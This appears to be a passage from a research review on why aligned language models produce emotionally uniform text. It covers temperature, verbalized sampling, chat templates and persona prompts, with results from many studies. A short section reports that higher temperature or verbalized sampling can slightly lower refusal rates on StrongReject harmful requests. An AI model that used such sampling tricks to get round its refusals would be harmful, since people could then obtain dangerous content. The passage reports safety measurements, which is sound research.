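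Min-p still removes the least likely words. A word is kept if its original probability, divided by that of the most likely word, is at least the min-p value raised to the power of the temperature T. In this example that threshold is 0.1², or 0.01, so a word that started at 0.5% would be removed.

None of these rules changes the order of the words by probability. "Relieved" ranks first in every column, and a higher temperature can only narrow the gap between it and "angry". An emotion with many different words can gain probability relative to one with few, but if training has made calm or cheerful words the most likely, they remain so.

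### Ten reviews each of 742 books

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, tested how these settings affect the emotional tone of book reviews written by models from 2023 and early 2024. They sampled ten human reviews for each of 742 books on Goodreads, the book review site. The models wrote ten reviews per book at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 and top-p values from 0.90 to 1.00. A classifier marked every review as positive (1) or negative (0).

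The study's main figure is the share of books with an average score above 0.95. With ten reviews per book, that means all ten were positive. The last column of the table below roughly estimates the share of individual reviews that are positive, assuming every book is equally likely to get a positive review. For example, if 70% of reviews are positive, the chance of ten positive reviews in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Since books differ, the true percentages must be somewhat lower than these estimates. All the model figures are for a temperature of 1.2 and no top-p cutoff.

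| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews | Implied share of positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama-2 (base model) | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna (Llama-2 after SFT) | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama-2-chat (SFT and preference tuning) | 82.1% | 98% |
| Llama-2-chat, impersonating named people | 58.1% | 95% |

The base model is close to the human reviewers, so the positivity came with post-training. The fall from 82.1% to 58.1% came from a prompt that asked for a review in the manner of one of ten public figures, such as Margaret Atwood and David Attenborough. By the rough conversion, this raised the number of negative reviews only from 2 in 100 to 5, while human reviewers wrote about 30. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all the books got only positive reviews with the plain prompt, and impersonation lowered the share of such books to 98.9% and 97.6%.

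These figures already include a moderately raised temperature. Raising it further to 1.5, without a top-p cutoff, left only 51% of Llama-2-chat's reviews readable, and 39% with impersonation. "Readable" means a perplexity of 20 or less, where perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. At the same temperature, a top-p of 0.90 kept about 99% of the reviews readable, but they were still far more positive than the human ones.

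Wu and colleagues print excerpts from four of the reviews they discarded as unreadable, and all four are gushing. One reviewer wants to shout about the book "to any and All in ear shot". Four excerpts prove little, but they are what we would expect from a tilt, where the grammar breaks down before the opinion changes.

The wording did become more varied. Llama-2-chat used 18,900 different words across all its reviews at the least random setting and 33,908 at a temperature of 1.2 without a cutoff, though some of the new words may be misspellings. The human reviews contained 85,334 different words.

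Wu and colleagues also tried a temperature that started at 10 and fell steadily to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. They hoped a random opening would lead to a different review, which the model could then finish coherently. The reviews were less varied in sentiment and topic than those generated at a constant temperature of 1.2.

Llama-2-chat could write criticism: when the prompt asked for a negative review, it nearly always wrote one. Negative reviews were missing only when the request was neutral, and no sampling setting that kept the text readable restored more than a small fraction of them. This is evidence against the idea that they were merely under-sampled.

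The study measures only the valence of emotion. It counts both a furious review and a mildly disappointed one as negative, and it has to label a review as either positive or negative even when the reader loved the prose but hated the ending.

### Ratings of emotion

Raising the temperature should work best when the whole answer is a single token, such as a rating from 1 to 6. If the model answers immediately, there is no long text to garble, and flattening the next-token distribution also flattens the distribution of answers, as in the idealized calculation for farewell letters.

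In their study of emotion ratings, Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised the temperature of six models, each to the highest setting at which it stayed coherent. Four of the six did not use a significantly wider range of the scale. Agreement with the human patterns worsened for three models, improved for one and stayed the same for two. The researchers conclude that the models favour the wrong part of the scale, rather than simply sampling the right answers too rarely.

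*Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) also found that raising the temperature made models' appraisal ratings only slightly more varied. An appraisal is a person's judgment of an event, such as how pleasant or controllable it is, and it shapes the emotion that follows. The paper compared the spread of models' ratings with that of human ratings. For Llama 3.3 70B, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 reduced the error in the variance by only 7%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a temperature of 1.25 reduced it by 11% but increased the error in the average rating by 21%.

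At lower temperatures, raising the temperature may add almost no emotional diversity. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulates emotions spreading through a crowd. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 increased the standard deviation of an agent's valence only from 0.025 to 0.028. In all 40 samples of each situation, the agents also chose the same facial expression, gesture and tone of voice. The paper presents this as a strength because its results do not depend on a finely tuned temperature.

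Research on other kinds of answers has also found that more varied outputs do not necessarily vary in the way people's answers do. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that a higher temperature made models' word associations more varied but less typical of those people give. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that when a model played various personas, its survey opinions remained too uniform even at high temperatures.

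### Stories from ten models

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared the plots of stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each, and had every model write two stories per prompt. Given one story as a reference, an automated judge picked which of two others had the more similar plot. It agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

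When one of the two candidate stories came from the same model as the reference, the judge usually picked it, 80% to 90% of the time for most models. But when the reference was human, the judge picked the other human story only 30.8% of the time. So a person's story tended to be closer to a model's version than to another person's, as if the models were writing the average of what people write.

The paper concludes that changing the temperature does little for preference-tuned models, but it tested this on only three of the ten models, the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints of the small OLMo 3 7B. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the similarity among the SFT checkpoint's outputs fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, while the two later checkpoints hardly changed. Top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three.

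This fits the idea that preference tuning sharpens a model so much that ordinary temperatures no longer make its output more varied. But Thennal D K and Hatzel did not test temperatures above 1, the range needed to reverse sharpening, so their result does not show that those temperatures would fail. Text also starts to lose coherence in that range.

The comparison covers only plot. Two stories with the same plot can differ in feeling, and a set of stories can all end in quiet acceptance even if their plots vary. Temperature may affect style even less than it affects plot. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1.

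### Good words among bad ones

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why sampling rules recover so little diversity. They studied 14 models and found two faults in the probabilities themselves.

Researchers have described a failure of order calibration in language models, meaning that good next tokens do not reliably rank above bad ones. To measure it, they forced a model to use a particular next token, let it finish the text with its most likely tokens, and had another model grade the result. In one story that began with "In", the token ranked 201st led to a good story about "Obsidian City". The token ranked 208th produced the non-word "Ineeded", while the one ranked 35,007th led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle. No cutoff can keep the token ranked 35,007th without also keeping the thousands ranked above it, many of them bad.

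The sentence about the letter was an easier case, because every sensible word in the table ranked above the nonsense. If "betrayed" were one of the 300 rare words, neither top-p nor min-p could pick it out.

The other fault, in shape calibration, is that a few good words have most of the probability, and the rest is spread over a very long tail of good and bad words. Raising the temperature moves probability away from those few words, but much of it goes to bad ones.

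Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that this trade-off builds up over a text. They define diversity as the effective number of valid answers (N_eff) divided by the number of valid answers that exist. They assume that probabilities fall geometrically with rank and that good words always rank first. If a text has m points with at least two good options, and the model must almost never produce an invalid text, diversity can be at most about 2⁻ᵐ. With ten such points, the limit is less than 0.1%.

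If a text has ten word choices, with ten good options for each, there are ten billion valid versions, so keeping only 0.1% of them still leaves ten million. Whether any of those are angry depends on which words rank first, which the theorem does not cover.

The researchers also estimated how much better a perfect filter would be. This filter allowed only tokens already graded as good for the first two tokens of an answer, and sampling then continued as normal. With it, the average distance in meaning between answers was 0.40. The best settings that kept at least 80% of answers valid reached 0.33 for top-k (which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens), 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and temperature alone. The scores varied by 0.11 to 0.15 around each average, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

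The assumption behind these remedies is only half right for variety in general, because the model's distribution contains good alternatives but probability alone is a poor guide to finding them. The study did not sort these alternatives by emotion. A grader that accepts any well-written, relevant text would accept both a furious story and a serene one, so the alternatives may be as even-toned as the usual answers.

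### The chat template

Chat software wraps each request in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found that the template itself makes the output less varied. They gave five small instruction-tuned models the same requests with the template and as plain text, and sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts per story dataset.

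Without the template, the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B's stories rose from 0.33 to 0.42 on one set of prompts and from 0.19 to 0.38 on another. The other four models also wrote more varied stories. Raising the temperature increased variety in both conditions, but much less with the template. The template therefore probably explains part of the disappointing results above, since people normally use assistants with their templates. Adding a request for diversity inside the template helped with some tasks, but for stories it closed only a small part of the gap between the two conditions.

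This is probably because the model saw these markers throughout its training as an assistant and learned to answer in a certain way whenever they appear. Yun and colleagues found that its next-token probabilities were more concentrated with the template than without it, starting early in the answer.

Removing the template also reduces performance. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers trained themselves, it lowered the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as length limits, from 0.309 to 0.165, compared with 0.180 for the base model. The score on school mathematics fell from 0.394 to 0.239, compared with 0.262 for the base model. Removing the template thus roughly cancelled the benefit of instruction training on these two tests, which suggests that the extra variety comes partly from the model behaving more like its base model. The plain prompt also did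 worse in a separate comparison of general answer quality.

A model trained without a template from the start avoided this loss, with an IFEval score of 0.314. On one set of story prompts, it also kept most of the extra variety (0.53, compared with 0.42 for the template and 0.55 for the plain prompt), but on the other two, its outputs were only slightly more varied than the templated model's.

Yun and colleagues measured meaning and topic, so their results do not show whether the additional stories are angrier or sadder. The remedy also requires running the model oneself or having an interface that accepts raw text.

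### Costs and availability

High temperatures harm output more when a task requires an exact answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, on school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Sampling rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
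| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |

Min-p preserves accuracy far better than the other two, but accuracy still falls by more than four fifths at a temperature of 2. Fiction should tolerate more randomness than calculation, because a story has many acceptable next words and a calculation has only one. But a long story with a fixed cast and a consistent plot also has many places where only one word is right, such as a character's name.

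Some commercial models do not let users change the temperature. OpenAI, for example, fixed it at 1 when it released its o1 reasoning models in 2024.

A higher temperature can also weaken a model's refusals, because refusals are sampled like any other answer. Wu and colleagues warn more broadly that a model reproducing the full range of human text would also reproduce its harmful and toxic parts, but they did not measure how often their more random settings produced such text.

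## Asking the model for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling is a prompt that asks a model for several answers at once, each with a stated probability. It can be used even by someone who cannot change the model's temperature. The method relies on the aligned model still having information about the range of answers people would give, even if it keeps producing the same one. If that is true of emotions, the prompt might bring back the missing ones without retraining.

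### The prompt and the draw

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, ask for five responses to a request such as "Write a short story about a bear". The prompt tells the model to give the text and a probability for each response, and to sample at random from the full distribution. The model writes all five in one reply, so the first two are part of its input when it generates the third. To collect 30 stories, the researchers send the same prompt six times. In their tests on poems, asking for more responses per reply raised diversity but lowered quality.

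The creative writing experiments used all 30 texts, so the stated probabilities had no effect after generation. In a conversation, software has to pick one reply. It can weight the draw by the stated probabilities or give every reply an equal chance. Suppose that five letters have stated probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the last is angry. A weighted draw picks the angry letter 5% of the time, while an equal draw picks it 20% of the time. For a weighted draw, the software must first rescale the probabilities if they do not add up to 1. In the paper's example of five jokes about coffee, they add up to 0.47.

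One variant has the model reason step by step before it writes the set. Another spreads the set over several turns, each asking for further alternatives. The prompt can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering this limit generally made poems, stories and jokes more varied. With factual questions, low limits led to more wrong answers, and below 0.01 the models often returned nothing. The limit is an imprecise way to vary emotion, because a letter can be unlikely for other reasons, such as having a ghost as its narrator, and still be forgiving rather than angry.

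### Why the form of the request should matter

The argument for the method starts from a model that has collapsed completely and always gives the single most likely response to a prompt. If asked for one joke, this model always tells the same one. If asked for five, it always gives the same list, but picking from the list at random gives each joke a one-in-five chance. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it also gives a fixed list, but drawing from the list according to those probabilities can make some jokes more common than others. Zhang and colleagues prove that a list with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution exactly if it includes every possible answer with the probability the base model gives it. If each stated probability is off by at most ε, so is the chance of drawing that answer.

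The proof shows that such a response exists, but not that a model would write it. Five letters also leave out nearly all possible letters, and a fully collapsed model would return the same five on every call. Real models vary from call to call, which helps the method but violates the proof's assumption.

There is good evidence that a model asked repeatedly for one answer keeps giving the same one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of cases. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always answered A. On some of their tasks, the model preferred one option so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

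The same model did far better when it described the distribution in one reply. Its error, which Jang and colleagues measured as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares), fell from 0.52 to 0.03. But the prompt had specified the target shares, so the model only had to repeat them. Their survey test is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. On 100 questions from American opinion polls, the distribution it gave when asked directly was 0.22 away from the real one, while the answers of 100 simulated respondents were 0.46 away. Verbalized sampling did about as well as the direct request. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency on nine tasks about human behaviour.

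This is the best evidence that models have usable information about how people differ. It is less certain that this information will show up in a set of letters. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the prompt as relieving the pressure to produce a single "typical" answer. That should help if post-training has only sharpened the model. If it has also tilted the model towards smooth, even-toned prose, all five letters may read that way, because the same training shaped how the model writes each of them.

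### What the stated probabilities refer to

A stated probability could mean how often the aligned model would give an answer, how often its base model would, or how often people would. Under the first meaning, the method would not restore diversity. A model that writes a forgiving letter 95 times in 100 would have to give it a probability of 0.95, so sampling by the stated probabilities would produce forgiving letters as often as before.

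However, the probabilities a model states do not seem to describe its own behaviour. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared two ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to choose destinations for flights from Indianapolis: asking repeatedly for one destination, and asking for a probability for each. The two resulting distributions were far apart, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.61 at a temperature of 1 (0 would mean they were identical).

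Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilities a model states approximate the distribution of its pretraining data. They asked models to list the US states with probabilities, and compared these with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, against 0.44 for a list that gives every state equal weight. So the probabilities were informative in this test. But there are only 50 states, and their names are easy to count. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes Zhang and colleagues' calibration checks as covering closed sets such as states, countries and programming languages. Nobody can count how often a particular 400-word letter occurs on the web, so its stated probability can't be checked this way.

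Studies of stated confidence, where a model estimates how likely it is to be right, have mixed results. *Hearsay or Fact?* reviews earlier work in which models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. When researchers asked GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities instead of one, calibration improved on two sets of questions and got worse on a third. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found stated confidence less reliable than the model's token probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that for the best models, a single stated probability of an event gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many responses, but for weak models it was a much poorer guide. All these studies concern facts or events, so researchers can check a probability against what turned out to be true,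 which they can't do for a task like writing a letter to a brother.

The probabilities may matter less than the method's name suggests. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of probability, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity, and none was clearly better than the rest. Perhaps asking for a number mainly prompts the model to vary its answers.

### Poems, stories and jokes

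In the main experiments, each model wrote 30 texts per prompt, with 100 prompts per task. The diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), shown as a percentage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the texts for quality. The table shows averages of the published results for nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

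| Request | Poems: diversity | Poems: quality | Stories: diversity | Stories: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.3 | 59.7 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 |
| With reasoning first | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 |
| Over several turns | 23.2 | 66.4 | 36.0 | 59.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that asking for several answers with probabilities makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting does. Asking for a plain list without probabilities produces roughly 60% to 65% of the diversity gain from the basic version of this method.

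*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. It tested models on simple questions with many right answers and measured the share of those answers each model covered. After 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% with a plain request for all answers and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Most of this gap came from the placement of the instruction. With both versions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, GPT-4o scored 76.3% without probabilities and 77.6% with them.

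Human readers also found the texts from verbalized sampling more varied. Zhang and colleagues recruited 30 people per task to rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For stories, the average was 2.74 with direct prompting, 2.76 with a list and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. For jokes, nearly all of the gain came with the list, which raised the average from 1.83 to 2.93, while verbalized sampling reached 3.01. The raters judged rhythm and imagery in poems, plot in stories, and setup and punchline in jokes, but they were not asked whether the texts differed in feeling.

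The test most relevant to alignment used Tulu 3 70B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Its base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout post-training, or two thirds of the base model's level. The prompt therefore avoids most of the loss during preference tuning, as expected if that stage mainly sharpens the model. It does not avoid the loss during SFT, which is when most of the conflict disappeared from OLMo's *New Yorker* continuations. Since any difference in meaning raises the score, whether or not it is emotional, the share of emotional range preserved could be much more or much less than two thirds.

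### A donor who changes his mind

The persuasion experiment is more relevant to emotion, because people often resist when asked for money. It used records of online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of a small payment to Save the Children. Models played the person being persuaded, each time with a real participant's persona, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader.

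Zhang and colleagues compared the donations with those in 200 human conversations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The average over nine models was 0.390 with direct prompting, 0.287 with a list and 0.198 with verbalized sampling. In the version of verbalized sampling that produced this result, the model chose how many candidates to write and software picked one with equal chances. With exactly five candidates and a weighted draw, the result was worse (0.246). Using the stated probabilities therefore brought no visible benefit, although the number of candidates also differed. A small model that the researchers trained on the human conversations reached 0.119.

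The simulated donors became more realistic as a group, but the models' average error in predicting what a particular person would give barely fell, from 0.649 to 0.625.

One printed conversation shows behavior that the summary figures don't capture. The simulated donor worries about groceries, offers ten cents, takes the offer back and ends with a bitter remark about having to choose between feeding one's own children and other people's. In the example from direct prompting, the donor gives a dollar and then trades thanks with the persuader until the conversation ends. The first conversation is more believable. But the researchers don't report how often donors resisted or changed their minds, or any measure of emotion, so these two examples are the only evidence on either point.

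### Different plots, similar feelings

The printed stories vary more in plot than in mood. For the opening "Without a goodbye", direct prompting gave three stories in which a woman called Elara has vanished, leaving a cold bed. Verbalized sampling gave one story in which a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, one in which the last star in the universe goes out, and one in which a DJ collapses behind his turntables. All three are still about sudden loss, and their narrators respond with disbelief, desolation or shock. Nobody is furious with the friend or glad that he has gone. The opening invites sadness, but it could also begin a story about someone escaping.

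Direct prompting produced two poems about grief that open with almost the same lines about slow, hot tears, and one of the poems ends in gentle consolation. Verbalized sampling produced one poem that describes grief as a breakdown of physics and another that describes it as a weary routine. Their imagery is much fresher, and the second poem's numbness is a real change of feeling. None of the four poems expresses guilt, relief or anger at the person who died.

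The stories about a bear are the best counterexample. Direct prompting kept producing an old bear walking slowly through a misty forest, while verbalized sampling produced a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle and another that descends from the stars, so the tone changed from elegy to comedy and awe. A neutral request seems to allow more variation in tone than one that already suggests an emotion, though a few chosen examples cannot establish this.

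The quality judge scored each poem and story on ten criteria, including "Emotionally Complex" and "Emotionally Engaging", but the published tables combine the scores into one figure. Separate scores would show whether the method makes individual texts more emotionally complex, but not whether the texts differ from one another, since 30 subtle poems about regret could all score highly. Measuring those differences would require labeling the emotions in each set, which none of the 2026 comparisons described here did.

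### A letter to an estranged brother

Suppose a novelist wants a range of letters to a brother whom the writer has not spoken to for six years. The usual prompt would ask for five letters with probabilities. The risk is that they mention five different occasions, such as a funeral, a wedding or an old photograph, and all end with an offer of peace. It may work better to ask about the feelings first:

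> Imagine 100 different people writing to a brother they have not spoken to for six years. List the main feelings in their letters, including mixed feelings such as love with resentment. Estimate how many of the 100 letters would express each.

Software then draws one feeling in proportion to these estimates, and a second prompt asks for a letter that expresses it. A program should make the draw because Jang and colleagues found that models are very bad at it. The evidence for using stated probabilities is strongest for short lists of categories, and this list of feelings is much like the answers in a survey. The procedure still depends on the model writing a convincingly angry letter when asked for one, and none of the studies above tested it.

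To check the result, the novelist needs letters that people wrote from the same instruction, because the emotional mix of human writing varies with the task, as it did across the three collections Li and colleagues studied. Readers should label the human and machine letters shuffled together, without knowing which are which, and be allowed to mark two feelings in the same letter. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

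| Main feeling, in per cent | Human letters | Five letters per prompt | Feelings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| Regret | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Anger | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Indifference | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Love and anger together | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The total variation distance from the human letters is 40 percentage points for the usual prompt and 10 for the prompt that starts with feelings. Assigning a fifth of the letters to each feeling would give a distance of 15 points, with too much indifference and too little mixed emotion. The readers should also rate intensity, because a letter that expresses only slight annoyance can still count as angry.

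Small samples give imprecise estimates. With 100 independent letters, a share of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Letters from the same reply are not independent, since the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its input, so the uncertainty has to be calculated from the number of replies rather than the number of letters.

### Quality, cost and refusals

The basic prompt tends to lower quality most in weaker models. In the story test, the quality score fell from 50.1 to 43.4 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 43.8 to 37.8 for Llama 3.1 70B, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 lost nothing. However, the larger GPT-4.1 also dropped, from 59.7 to 54.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the added complexity of the task. They also report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Their tables broadly support this for poems, but not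 for stories, where GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about as much as the larger models in their families.

Newer models can lose quality too. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models with the version that asks for unlikely answers. The judge's score fell from 89.7 with direct prompting to 85.2 for GPT-5.4, and from 90.6 to 83.2 for the small GPT-5-nano. The paper's own method, in which a separately trained model first writes creative cues for the prompt, gave less varied answers but raised the judge's score on all four models. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure that merged several aspects of creativity.

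Length is a more practical problem. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) found that verbalized sampling produced single-sentence stories unless the prompt set a target length, which in this case was 400 words. One sentence leaves little room for a change of feeling. But at 400 words each, a user who requests five letters and wants only one has to wait and pay for about 2,000 words, then discard four fifths of them. A user who keeps all five pays little more than five separate requests would cost.

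A prompt that draws out rarer answers might also draw out harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 353 harmful requests from StrongReject, a benchmark for attempts to get around a model's safety training. They gave the requests to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each response was a refusal.

| Request | Refusals, in per cent |
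|---|---|
| One answer | 98.22 |
| Plain list | 97.20 |
| Verbalized sampling | 97.45 |
| With reasoning first | 97.81 |
| Over several turns | 97.91 |

Out of 353 requests, this amounts to about nine failures to refuse with basic verbalized sampling and six with direct prompting. The difference is smaller than the reported spread around each average. The plain list led to slightly more failures than either, so the probabilities do not seem to cause the extra failures. When a model refused, its five refusals varied in wording and tone, from a flat "I can't assist with that request" to a plea to respect nature.

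An average refusal rate does not measure how often at least one answer in a set was harmful, which is what matters to a user who reads all five. The published results also include no separate figure for the version that asks only for unlikely answers, where harmful answers seem most likely. The benchmark consists of requests that a model ought to refuse outright. It does not cover legitimate requests such as a letter to an estranged brother, where the harder question is how cruel the angriest of the five letters can acceptably be.

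## Personas and direct requests for an emotion

When a model's answers all express similar emotions, assigning a different persona to each answer should add variety, and naming an emotion should make a single answer express it. Personas therefore test the model's diversity, while named emotions test its control. A model can have plenty of control even if its unprompted range is narrow. Llama-2-chat, for example, nearly always wrote a negative book review when asked for one but almost never did so otherwise. Both methods assume that the model can still produce the missing emotions when prompted.

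### Simulated people who differ

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether persona prompts make a model answer like a population of different people. It used ten open models with 7 billion parameters each, in five pairs where one model had been aligned to human or AI preferences and the other had not. In one task, the model named the colour it most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each simulated person answered twice. The simulated people differ from one another if one person's two answers are closer together than the answers of two different people. If they are just as far apart, the model is answering like one person whose answers vary at random.

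Human participants scored 15.82 on a measure of this difference, and no model reached that level. Each persona combined a random race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Sentences from unrelated Wikipedia articles, some with their words shuffled, added more variety than the personas or a higher temperature, but all the gains were small. In a regression, the coefficient was 0.294 for added text of any kind and 0.093 for temperature, while alignment lowered the score by 0.495.

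In the other task, real and simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Two simulated people disagreed at least as often as two real ones. But a clustering analysis rarely found more than one underlying concept among the simulated people, so most of their disagreement was noise.

The study concerns concepts rather than emotion, and its models are now old, but the same test would suit emotional diversity. For example, if personas write letters to an estranged brother, one who bears a grudge should be angry in every sample, and a forgiving one should not. Shuffled text might make the letters differ without producing either character.

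Personas add more diversity when they are chosen to differ from one another. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite personas and kept those whose descriptions were furthest in meaning from the rest. They asked Gemma 4 31B for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a tin can. These personas made the answers 78.8% more diverse than the task prompt alone did, and 98.5% of the answers were still valid. *Persona Generators* (2026) reports a similar gain in semantic diversity for comedy writing and conflict resolution.

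Neither result shows a wider range of emotion. A beekeeper persona and an astronaut persona are semantically far apart, but both may write warm, reflective letters. Choosing personas by what they stand to gain or lose would probably help more. If a village school is closing, the head teacher may be heartbroken, a bullied pupil delighted, and a parent who moved house for the school furious. Their emotions depend more on how they appraise the event than on their jobs or ages.

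Personality profiles alone are less precise. *Persona-E²* (2026) compares models' predictions with the emotions that people of different personalities reported for the same events. The models usually came close but missed the exact emotion, and adding a personality profile improved the predictions of larger models but worsened those of smaller ones. Murthy and colleagues cite earlier research in which models given demographic labels misrepresented marginalised groups and understated the differences within them. Ten personas can therefore produce ten emotions by stereotyping each group, which would raise a diversity score but make the set less like human writing.

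### Clients who cooperate too readily

Simulated therapy clients offer more direct evidence about emotion, because trainees need to practise with people who are guarded, hostile or ambivalent. The simplest method puts the client's full profile in the system prompt. According to *PatientAct* (2026), this produces fluent clients who disclose readily, accept the therapist's view and resolve their problems within one session. Adding a label such as "resistant" changes the client's behaviour only superficially, and the client then resists a kind therapist as well as a dismissive one.

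Experts who assessed a simulated distressed client in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) similarly found it too agreeable and polished, and some study participants suggested giving it several emotions at once. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) also describes existing simulators as too receptive and positive, and trains a simulator on examples of resistance instead of relying on the prompt.

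A resistant client persona needs rules for when to open up. She might talk freely about her insomnia, refuse to discuss her mother, and become a little more open each time the therapist drops the subject. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) describes a similar earlier system, which recalculates the patient's emotional state after every exchange and uses it to steer the next reply. This varies the patient's emotions within one conversation, but variety across conversations still requires different patients.

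### Asking for an emotion by name

In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) used the same questions to measure a model's default tone and how well that tone could be controlled. They put 40 factual and 40 subjective questions to gpt-3.5-turbo, now obsolete, at a temperature of 0. With no emotion in the prompt, a classifier labelled 55 of the answers neutral, 23 joyful, one angry and one fearful. None were sad, disgusted or surprised. The effective number of categories (N_eff) is 2.1 out of seven.

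Much of that neutrality is appropriate, since factual questions such as the capital of France don't call for emotion. The subjective questions are more informative. The model gave 21 joyful and 17 neutral answers to them, and its only angry and fearful answers were also to these questions. Judging how many answers should have been angry would require human answers to the same questions.

The researchers then requested each of six emotions for every question, which gave 480 answers per prompting strategy. The F1 score below measures how well the classifier's labels matched the requested emotions, where 1 is a perfect match.

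| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction to express the emotion | 0.738 |
| Best persona (a man called Paul) | 0.739 |
| Examples written by people | 0.785 |
| Examples written by a language model | 0.605 |
| Examples from an emotion dataset | 0.533 |
| Best prompt with step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.533 |
| Fine-tuning on 96 human-written examples | 0.743 |

So a model whose default outputs were almost all neutral or joyful could usually express the other emotions when asked. Most personas, including an expert in emotional expression and a person experiencing the emotion, made no difference or lowered the score. Human-written examples helped most, but the score depended heavily on which examples were used. With six examples that a different author wrote for a different question, the score was only 0.645. The model also copied other features of its examples, such as the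 emojis and hashtags in those written by a language model.

This scoring counts mild irritation and fury equally as anger. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) also measured degree. They gave 12 small open models a persona and one of 25 emotional states, formed from five levels of valence and five of arousal, and had a classifier estimate both in the replies. The models matched the requested valence better than the requested arousal. The rank correlation between requested and estimated levels was 0.78 for valence and 0.17 for arousal in Mistral 7B, and 0.72 and 0.39 in Llama 3 8B. In several other models, the emotion in the replies barely changed with the request.

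A model can achieve a perfect rank correlation and still respond weakly to requests. If a user requests valence levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model delivers 3, 3.25, 3.5, 3.75 and 4, the correlation is 1 because the order is right, but the gain is only 0.25 and the request for a very negative answer produces a neutral one. Fazzi and colleagues found errors of this size in the four best models. Replies were often more than two points too positive on the five-point scale when the prompt requested negative valence, and up to one point too low in arousal when it requested high arousal.

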